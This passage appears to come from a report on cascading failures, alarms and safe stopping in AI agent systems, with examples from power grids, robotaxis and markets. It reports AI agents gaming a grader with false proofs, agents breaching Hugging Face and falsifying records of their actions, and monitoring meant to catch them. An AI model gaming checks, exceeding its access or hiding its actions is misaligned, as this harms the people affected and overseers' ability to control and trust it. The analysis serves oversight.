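One way to keep most of the benefit of sharing load is to limit how much each cell accepts from the others. Suppose each of 20 cells can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Without sharing, a cell that suddenly receives 130 fails, even though the other 19 have spare capacity for 380 between them. If each of the others accepts up to 5 extra requests a second, the overloaded cell can handle a surge of up to 195, and each of the others still has room for at least 15 more. If retries push the surge past 195, only the overloaded cell fails.

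### Fewer small failures, larger big ones?

Another objection is that limits which prevent small failures may make large ones more likely. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulation of a power grid in which demand grows slowly and engineers strengthen lines that fail in a blackout. When the researchers prevented overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, as skilled operators might, small blackouts became rarer. But with fewer blackouts to prompt improvements, the grid's margins shrank, and in the long run large blackouts became more common. The researchers compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up for a huge one.

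This would be a bad trade. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) found from historical records that large blackouts carry more total risk than medium-sized ones, although they are rarer.

Real grids may not behave like the simulated one. The result assumes a long-run balance, and Dobson, Carreras and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to it. The result also depends on how engineers prevent small failures. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, the N-1 policy made small blackouts rarer without making large ones noticeably more likely, because it added capacity before anything failed. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) found, in a different model, that maintenance ahead of failures suppressed large blackouts. Preventing small failures therefore seems to be dangerous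 when it leaves the underlying weakness in place.

A team that runs AI agents could easily do this. If the refund agent's ceiling stops a fault every month without anyone noticing, nobody loses money, and after a year someone may propose raising the ceiling or giving the agent more to do. The shop can guard against this by treating every payment the ceiling stops as an incident and finding out why the agent tried to make it.

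## Detecting growth in time to act

A ceiling on spending or actions gives people more time to act, but someone still has to notice the fault and stop it. Most alarms respond to a single event that breaks a rule, such as a payment above a set amount or a command the agent has no right to run. A cascade can fail to trigger these alarms because every step in it may be permitted. Knight Capital's router sent ordinary orders, and each MCAS command stayed within its limit. The number of orders and commands was unusual, so an alarm for cascades has to measure how a quantity, such as the number of actions, changes over time.

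### What to measure

One signal is the growth rate of anything the system does more of when it is in trouble, such as retries, restarts, messages between agents or spending. If a count rises from *N*₁ in one period to *N*₂ in the next, and each period lasts *t*, it doubles every

*t* · ln 2 / ln(*N*₂/*N*₁)

If retries rise from 1,000 in one ten-minute period to 1,400 in the next, the doubling time is about 21 minutes. A rise from 10 to 14 gives the same doubling time but is much weaker evidence, because two counts that small often differ by 4 or 5 by chance.

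Rapid growth may also end before anyone measures it. On the main message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages after three hours, so the number of agents had doubled about every 31 minutes. Over the next three hours only 23 more agents joined, and traffic fell from about 400 messages an hour to about 255. A monitor switched on after the first three hours would have recorded a busy board that was calming down.

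Comparing useful work with total work helps distinguish a fault from a busy day, since total work grows in both. When an online shop holds a sale, requests and answers rise together. In the earlier example of the database stuck in retries, a utilization gauge would have shown the database working at full capacity, even though none of its answers arrived in time to be useful. For agents, the equivalent measure is steps or spending per finished task.

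This signal depends on an accurate measure of "useful". In Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents, the grader accepted false proofs, so the agents appeared to solve problems about twice as fast once they started cheating. A sudden improvement that nobody can explain should therefore trigger an alarm too.

The third signal is the same claim or action appearing in many agents. Xie and colleagues define a "false consensus" as a state in which the share of agents that have adopted an error stays above a threshold for a set number of rounds. The waiting period filters out brief fluctuations but can use up most of the time available. In the five-agent mesh described earlier, the calculated share went from 20% to 41%, 68% and 88% in three rounds. An alarm triggered by two rounds above 50% would go off at 88%, whereas one triggered by a doubling would go off at 41%. Searching for identical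 wording would miss agents that rely on the claim without repeating it. True claims also spread, so a monitor should record how many independent sources a claim has.

### How far a fault grows before the stop

The time that matters runs from the start of the growth to the moment the system stops. It includes the time people need to detect the growth, decide what to do and act. If each trip round the loop takes a time τ and multiplies the harm by *g*, the harm grows over that period by a factor of

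*g*^*n*, where *n* = (detection + decision + action) / τ

Suppose ten agents hold a false claim, each round of messages takes 15 minutes, and the gain is 1.26. The number of agents holding the claim then doubles every three rounds, or 45 minutes. If people take 15 minutes to detect the growth, 25 to decide and 20 to stop the agents, four rounds pass in that hour. The number grows by a factor of 1.26⁴ ≈ 2.5, to about 25 agents when the system stops.

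An hour would be a quick response. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's staff began to stop the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, ten agents doubling at the same rate would have become about 1,700.

If a loop doubles the number of failed parts every second, one failure becomes a million in 20 seconds. An engineer who responds within a minute arrives 40 seconds after the millionth part has failed, so cutting the response time from an hour to a minute would make no difference.

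The harm a company can bear is a more useful starting point for working out how long it has to act. If the harm can grow tenfold before it passes that limit, the company has 3.3 doublings. That is two and a half hours if the harm doubles every 45 minutes, and 3.3 seconds if it doubles every second. If people need longer than that to respond, the company has to either let a machine stop the system or slow the loop enough for people to keep up.

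People also respond more slowly as alarms multiply. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems. If one alert takes half an hour to check and the number of alerts doubles every 45 minutes, a single responder falls behind within an hour or two. Grouping alerts from the same loop helps because the responder then makes one decision instead of dozens.

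### A test that adds up small signs

An alarm on single readings has to ignore ordinary variation, so it also ignores growth that is still small. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they are unlikely to be chance. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives it in this form:

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*)

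*z*ₙ is how far the latest reading lies above normal, in standard deviations. Subtracting *k* pulls the sum *C* back towards zero while the readings are normal. The best *k* is half the size of the increase the engineer wants to catch. The alarm goes off when *C* passes a threshold *h*.

Suppose a service normally makes 100 retries a minute, with a standard deviation of 10. A fault adds 5 retries a minute, and that excess grows by 10% every minute. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, and leaving out random variation, the sum develops like this:

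| Minute | Retries | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 0 |
| 5 | 107 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 112 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 114 | 4.7 |
| 13 | 116 | 5.8, alarm |

An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 130 retries, would go off in minute 20, when the excess is twice as large. If the excess doubled every minute instead, both alarms would go off in minute 4. The test is therefore most useful against slow growth. Against a fast loop, taking readings more often helps more, because the delay is counted in readings. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that a delay of 60 readings lasts two months if readings are daily and one second if there are 60 a second.

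The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two alarms when a level rises once and stays there. CUSUM takes 10.4 readings on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation, while the single-reading alarm takes 43.9. Even so, CUSUM gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings compared with one every 370. The single-reading alarm is slightly faster for a rise of three standard deviations, at 2.0 readings compared with 2.6, and many engineers run both alarms.

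A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The false-alarm times below come from Bourazas's slides and are for a monitor that takes one reading a minute and looks only for increases. The delays are calculated from an approximation in the same slides. For *k* = 0.5 and a rise of one standard deviation, the delay is about 2(*b* − 1 + *e*^(−*b*)) readings, where *b* = *h* + 1.166.

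| Threshold *h* | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 2.8 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 3.5 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| 4.4 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 5.1 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 10.5 minutes |

From the top row to the bottom, false alarms become 20 times rarer and the delay grows by less than six minutes. If the harm doubles every 45 minutes, the extra delay lets it grow by about 9%. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a general bound that explains why the delay grows so little in comparison. The average time to a false alarm is at least *e*^*h*, where *h* is the threshold, so it rises exponentially with *h*, while the delay in this example rises by only about two readings for each unit of *h*.

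The trade-off between false alarms and delay gets worse with many separate monitors. A company that runs this test on each of 1,000 agents, with the threshold at 5.1, would get a false alarm about once a minute. To reduce that to one a day, it would have to raise the threshold to about 12.3, and the delay would grow to 25 minutes. Monitoring the agents' total activity works much better if the fault affects all of them. If each of 1,000 independent agents rises by one standard deviation, their total rises by about 32 of its own standard deviations. But three runaway agents would go unnoticed in that total, so the company needs both kinds of monitor.

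These figures also assume that each reading is independent of the one before, which isn't true in a feedback loop, even a harmless one. In a loop with a gain of 0.5, half of any disturbance remains at the next reading. According to Bourazas, this much correlation cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one, using data from normal operation, and run the test on the prediction errors.

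### Slower recovery as an early warning

All these signals appear once the growth has begun. A loop may also give a warning beforehand, because a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as its gain approaches 1. With a gain of 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one trip. With 0.9 that takes about 7 trips, and with 0.99 about 69. Random disturbances pile up in the meantime, so the readings vary more. If each trip adds random noise with a variance of 1, the variance of the readings is

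1 / (1 − *g*²)

which is 1.3, 5.3 and 50 for the same three gains. Successive readings also become more alike, and in this simple loop the correlation between them equals *g*. An engineer could therefore estimate the gain without disturbing the system at all.

The best evidence for early warning signs comes from ecology. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012) reported signs of slowing in power grid models and in measurements from the disturbance that blacked out much of western North America on 10 August 1996.

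The grid result has a weakness that the lake experiment avoids, because the researchers already knew that the 1996 disturbance had ended in a blackout. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) call this the prosecutor's fallacy. They simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance and found that common warning signs gave more false positives than usual in the period before each collapse. Someone who studies only systems that collapsed will therefore tend to find warning signs even when the collapse happened by chance. A fair test also counts how often the same signs appear in systems that don't collapse.

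Slower recovery may also be a poor warning of the kind of failure that retries cause. After a half-second stop, the database in the earlier example recovers in 0.17 seconds at a load of 250 requests a second, in 0.75 seconds at 600 and in 4.5 seconds at 900. The recovery time rises smoothly, with no abrupt change at 250, the load above which a long enough stop can trap the database. Recovery time measures how close the database is to its capacity, but the danger comes from a disturbance larger than any so far. Some faults also arise without a gradual build-up. The attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly once one agent discovered a flaw, and no measurement of the agents' earlier behaviour would have predicted when that would happen.

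### Alarms on AI agents

Detectors that work well on factory measurements have done poorly on language models so far. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several on long conversations. The researchers developed their rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. For each model, they used 18 conversations with built-in drift and 12 without.

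- A cumulative-sum test caught 6 of the 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma, within 33 turns.
- A threshold on a measure that needs no answer key caught 11 and 16. It also raised an alarm in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.

These models are old and 18 conversations is a small sample, but the explanation matters for newer systems too. In ordinary conversations, the models' performance began to decline from the first turn, so there was no healthy period to define normal performance. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the best configuration detected only 6.7% of the changes in these conversations.

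OpenAI would have had the same difficulty in July. Its agents had been leaving one another notes since May, so a baseline drawn from June would have counted them as normal. Updating the baseline regularly doesn't solve this, because the monitor will then miss slow growth. But *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift. A limit on the absolute level, based on how much harm the company can bear, needs no baseline and is a useful backstop for both kinds of baseline.

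Asking a language model to judge every step also adds the cost of an extra call per step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) instead runs cumulative-sum tests on how surprising an agent's activity is, and uses a model as judge only when those tests raise an alarm. A company can then set the first threshold low, because most false alarms trigger a model call instead of waking an engineer.

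### Finding the agent and the step at fault

After an alarm, responders usually want to know where the failure started. A failed run can contain hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing them by hand as prohibitively expensive. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed using a language model instead, and built the Who&When benchmark from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems to test this. Their best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

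Later work has improved on this. *FALAT* (2026) searches along the dependencies between steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave the Who&When logs to newer models. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues built a second benchmark from 220 failed runs that records everything each agent read as well as what it wrote.

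| Source | Runs tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT*, best configuration | Who&When, short runs | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT*, best configuration | Who&When, long runs | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short runs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long runs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
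| Chen and colleagues, full record | Their own benchmark | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and re-running | Their own benchmark | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so a random guess at the step would be right about 11% of the time in short runs and 3% in long ones. The models do far better than that, but even Opus 5 misses the step in nearly two out of three long runs. Small differences between models mean little here. The percentages in the study by Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in identifying the step in long runs (39.3% to 35.7%) comes from a single run.

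Good records make failures much easier to trace. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%. They also found that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because people also disagree about the cause. The study's expert annotators initially scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

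This is difficult partly because it isn't obvious what counts as the cause. If one agent invents a fact and a checker misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. The Who&When labels instead mark the earliest error that led to the failure. Identifying the checker's step is often more useful for repairing a system.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models contain more information about the cause of a failure than they give in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models, and with Qwen 7B it found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 12.7% when they asked the model directly. But only the classifier had been trained on labelled failures, so some of the gap may reflect what it learned about failing steps in this benchmark rather than information the model already had.

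These methods will probably do worse during an emergency than the table suggests. Most of the results of Chen and colleagues come from tests in which the method was given the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and from 30.3% to 26.1% for identifying the step, and responders to a live incident rarely have the correct answer. The benchmarks also assume that each failure has one decisive step, but in a cascade the first error may no longer matter. The database stuck in retries stays stuck after its original fault is over, so even perfect attribution would point responders to a fault that is already fixed. To stop the growth, they need to break the loop at any point, and they can look for the first error afterward.

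### OpenAI's rules for alarms and pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set itself time limits for responding to alerts about its agents. Automated monitors check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round security. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

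The most important change is that a test now pauses when staff are unsure about an alert. In June, they traced an alert to agents using a message board and let the test continue. That activity was real but looked harmless, and a responder who judged similar activity harmless today might still record a false alarm. The new rule will work only if "false" means that the activity did not happen, not that it seems unimportant.

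On 11 July, an hour would have been too slow to stop the agents from sharing working credentials but fast enough to prevent most of the damage, provided the pause itself took little time. A Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data to an agent at 04:38 UTC. If a monitor had recognised this at once and staff had used the full hour, the pause would have come at 05:38. The agents had already shared the credentials on their board at 05:04, but participation in the attack began to climb steeply only at about 06:00, and no agent ran its own code on a server until 16:07.

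OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is plausible because agents reached the internet and set up their boards on 8 July, more than two days before the breach, and wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents put much effort into falsifying the record of their actions but little into disguising their reasoning.

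It is still an estimate made in hindsight, by a company that knew which runs to look at and what to look for. OpenAI doesn't say how many pages the same monitor would have sent about harmless runs. If the monitor examined 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would get 100 false pages a day, which would take 50 hours to check at half an hour each, and they would soon stop treating pages as urgent. Wijk and colleagues did not check the estimate, because OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were outside the scope of their investigation. A page also doesn't stop a run by itself, as the alerts of June and early July showed.

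OpenAI could test the claim with a comparison group, as Carpenter's team did with theirs. It would run the monitor on several months of ordinary tests and on incidents not used to design it, then publish how often it paged someone in each group.

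## Stopping a system without adding to the harm

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. A car that halts can block an ambulance, and an agent that halts halfway through a payment can leave the money missing. OpenAI's time limits for alerts determine when staff must pause a test, but a designer also has to choose a safe state, the condition a system enters when it must stop its normal work. The right choice depends on what is happening around the system, which the system may have misjudged.

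### A car that stopped and then moved: San Francisco, 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless taxi run by Cruise ran over her. The taxi stopped, then pulled forward again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent, both of which it had hired.

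| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The taxi began to brake and steer away. |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, and reached 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 | The traction control cut in because her body was resisting the car's movement. |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel speeds triggered a second stop. |
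| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest. |

The software was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a severe collision, and to pull over to the outermost lane after a milder one. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software inferred from the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The pedestrian was so close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software recorded a side impact and selected the pull-over response. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it started driving to find a better place to stop.

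Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The taxi did what its designers intended for a minor side collision, but staying still would have been safer.

Pulling over had a purpose, though. A car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block a fire engine, and San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars that did get in the way. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the standard behind this term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be minimal. (Philip Koopman is a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University.)

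A rough calculation shows why the taxi should have stayed put. Suppose dragging a trapped person does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane until someone can check. Moving is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 1,000. A car that has just hit something and lost track of it doesn't have enough information to put the chance that low.

Cruise also graded its stops for malfunctions, on a scale of five levels:

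1. With a harmless fault, the car carries on until the end of the day.
2. With a fault it can tolerate, it finishes its trip and returns for repair.
3. With a fault that puts its driving at risk, it pulls over and parks.
4. If it has partly lost its main driving system, a backup slows it gradually and steers it away from dangerous places such as intersections.
5. If it has lost the main system completely, it stops quickly in its lane.

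This scale measures how well the car can still drive, and it lets a car that drives better travel further before stopping. That makes sense for a broken sensor, but it is the wrong measure when a person is under the car, because the car could still drive perfectly well.

The scale did eventually limit the damage. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but the wheel sensors detected a problem with the car's movement, and the car entered one of the degraded states. Unlike the software that had recorded a side impact, this check did not depend on locating the pedestrian. But Koopman notes that the state called for a gradual stop, and the taxi took another three seconds to come to rest.

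Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and saw that the taxi was already pulling over. The first stop had lasted about a twentieth of a second, too short for them to step in. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed at least their approval before it moved again.

### Hundreds of cars that waited for people: San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, did have its cars wait for approval, and that caused a different problem. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

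According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day during a large power cut. Waymo had cars ask staff for confirmation, a precaution it introduced when the service was new and which had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood still at intersections, adding to the congestion.

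Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. There was little trouble in the first few hours. The requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself.

A queue like this can form quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each handle two requests a minute, or 40 in total. At 35 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait two and a half minutes. Waiting is the cautious choice for each car, but together the waiting cars block the streets. If the congestion then makes intersections harder to judge, more cars request help and the queue grows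 faster. Waymo's account supports the first half of this feedback loop, from requests to congestion, but gives no figures for the second, from congestion to more requests.

Accounts differ on how much harm the stops did. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, and said that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Officials described worse effects at a city hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. The count of 63 cars that people had to retrieve is consistent with Waymo's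 figures, since it is just under 4% of 1,593.

Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so they can react sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which lets the cars there cross dark intersections with fewer requests. This should shorten the queue considerably, but it also means fewer human checks at those intersections. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the changes are enough, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

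Both changes deal with power cuts, but cars can get stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Waiting was therefore safe only while the battery lasted. A designer who chooses waiting as the safe state should also decide how long the system can wait and what happens after that.

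A company that expects trouble can reduce the number of cars it may have to stop. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A larger fleet would presumably have caused more jams.

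Sending every car away at once can create another jam. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The depots were also a weak point because some of Waymo's facilities had lost power that afternoon.

### A five-second pause: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock and futures exchanges have long used automatic pauses, called circuit breakers, to interrupt panic selling. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the joint findings that the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published that September.

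They traced the trigger to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. On a calm day, high volume means that plenty of people are willing to buy. That afternoon, volume rose because high-speed traders were quickly reselling contracts to one another, so the program sold faster even though few people wanted to keep what they had bought.

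If every contract the program sells leads to *r* trades in the next minute, the program then sells another 0.09*r* contracts in response. The loop's gain is above 1 if *r* is more than about 11, which would happen if each contract were traded a dozen times in a minute. A limit on price or time would have broken the loop, because the program would have stopped selling as prices collapsed.

Instead, the market's own safeguard stopped the cascade. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 of the roughly 80,000 net contracts sold by investors of this kind since 2:32. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised and began to rise, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program kept running until 2:51.

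If the program sold the full 75,000 contracts, it sold more than half of them after the pause, while the market was rising. The pause worked without removing the fault that started the cascade, because it gave buyers time to come back and interrupted the rapid reselling.

This is still one event, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause. The pause also protected only the market it applied to. At about the same time, individual shares went through a second crisis, and some briefly traded for a cent. In June, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for single shares whose price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded that five seconds had worked well in May but might be too short after important news. Trading programs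 can recalculate in five seconds, but people need far longer to read and understand an announcement.

### A breaker that may have sped up the selling: China, January 2016

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on 4 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

The breaker tripped on its first day. CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016) recounts that trading stopped at about 1:13 p.m. and that prices plunged as soon as it resumed, which closed the market. Three days later the market closed again within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), said that it had amplified the swings it was supposed to calm. (BOFIT is a research institute at the Bank of Finland.)

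In the suspected mechanism, which economists call a magnet effect, people sell sooner as prices approach the limit because they fear being unable to sell later. Suppose a fund needs cash today. Selling all its shares at once, instead of gradually, would cost it 1% of their value, and being unable to sell would cost it 3%. If there is a 10% chance that the market will close, waiting costs 0.3% on average, so the fund waits. If the chance is 50%, waiting costs 1.5% on average, so the fund sells at once. Its sales push prices closer to the limit, which gives other funds the same reason to sell.

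The two limits were also unusually close together. World Finance's *China scraps its circuit breaker mechanism* compares them with the American limits, which pause trading after falls of 7% and 13% and close the market at 20%. When trading resumed after the first pause in China, a further fall of two percentage points would end the day's trading, whereas the first two American limits are six points apart.

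The fall has other explanations. Fortune (2016) reported that the regulator insisted the breaker was not the main cause, though it conceded that the breaker had done more harm than good. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) points to a ban on share sales by large shareholders that was due to expire on 8 January. Some analysts expected over a trillion yuan of shares to come onto the market, so investors had a reason to sell first with or without a breaker. On 8 January, with the breaker gone, the index dipped and then rose by 2.04% (Jackson, 2016, *China reverses course on circuit-breaker mechanism*). That fits the magnet effect, but a single day's rise is weak evidence for it.

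Research on trading within each day has not settled the question. Economists have compared how prices moved near the limits with how they moved at other times, and some found no magnet effect. The breaker was in force for four trading days and tripped on two of them, so there is very little data to detect an effect or rule one out. The regulator was probably right to withdraw it, since it had closed the market twice in a week and shown no benefit.

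A software agent that can see its budget running out, or expects a shutdown at a certain time, might also hurry to start large jobs before the limit. A company can test for this by showing the remaining budget to a random half of its agents and comparing how much each half does near the end.

### Handing control to something simpler

A stop works best if it begins while the system can still stop safely. One method for ensuring this is runtime assurance, which combines a complex controller that does the normal work with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over now, and switches control to it before that stops being true. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller are safe, but not that the complex controller is safe in every situation.

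For a car heading towards an obstacle, the simple controller could just brake. At a speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes take hold and a deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch to braking before the gap shrinks to that distance. If it checks ten times a second, the car can travel another metre between checks, so the monitor should switch when the gap is at least 18.5 metres.

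| Speed | Deceleration | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4 m/s² | 17.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 2 m/s² (slippery road) | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 60 m |

The guarantee holds only if these figures are correct. If the monitor assumes a dry road when the road is slippery, it switches at 17.5 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. A monitor that always assumes the worst stops the car constantly, and needless stops can also cause harm, as they did during the power cut in San Francisco.

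Exponent calculated that the Cruise taxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely only by braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was when she landed in its lane. The taxi began braking about half a second later. Once that deadline has passed, a backup can make a crash less severe but can't prevent it.

The crash also shows that a monitor needs its own source of information. The software that classified the collision relied on the same tracking as the software that drove the car, so both made the same mistake, which the wheel sensors did not share. A backup that brakes would also have been no help if it had returned control after a twentieth of a second.

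Software also has something like a stopping distance. Suppose an agent is sending 20 wrong e-mails a second, a stop order takes effect after 30 seconds, and the mail service has another 500 of the agent's e-mails queued that nobody can cancel. After the order, another 20 × 30 + 500 = 1,100 e-mails will go out. If the company can tolerate at most 5,000, it has to give the order by the time 3,900 have gone out.

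Runtime assurance suits systems whose limits engineers can write down, such as a distance, a temperature or spare capacity on a server. It is harder to apply to an agent that edits contracts or reorganises files, because nobody has a formula for a safe set of contracts and no simple program could take over the work. The backup for such agents is usually some form of stop, and the designer has to choose which kind.

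### Freeze, finish, undo or hand over

Suppose an agent refunds a customer in two steps. It marks the order as refunded, then sends the money. If it stops between them, the records show a refund that the customer never received. The agent could stop in any of these ways:

| Way to stop | What it means here | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Do nothing more | The customer has no money, and the record is wrong |
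| Finish | Send the money, then start no new refunds | The refund may itself be the mistake |
| Undo | Remove the mark from the order | The agent may reverse a refund that was correct |
| Hand over | Give the case to an employee | The employee may be busy, or not know which step came last |

Letting an agent finish a short task is usually best when the fault lies elsewhere. If the agent itself may be faulty, letting it finish spreads the fault. Databases avoid part of the problem of half-finished work by grouping several changes into one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. The transaction doesn't cover a payment that goes through another company's system.

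Freezing usually leaves the other choices open. Say an agent has sent 400 of 1,000 refunds when an alarm suggests that the amounts are wrong. If it freezes, 600 customers wait a little longer. If it finishes, there may be 600 more wrong payments. If it reverses the 400 and the alarm turns out to be false, the company has taken money back from 400 people who were owed it. The same reasoning favours staying still after a collision, because the car can still pull over later, but it can't undo the harm if it moves and drags someone.

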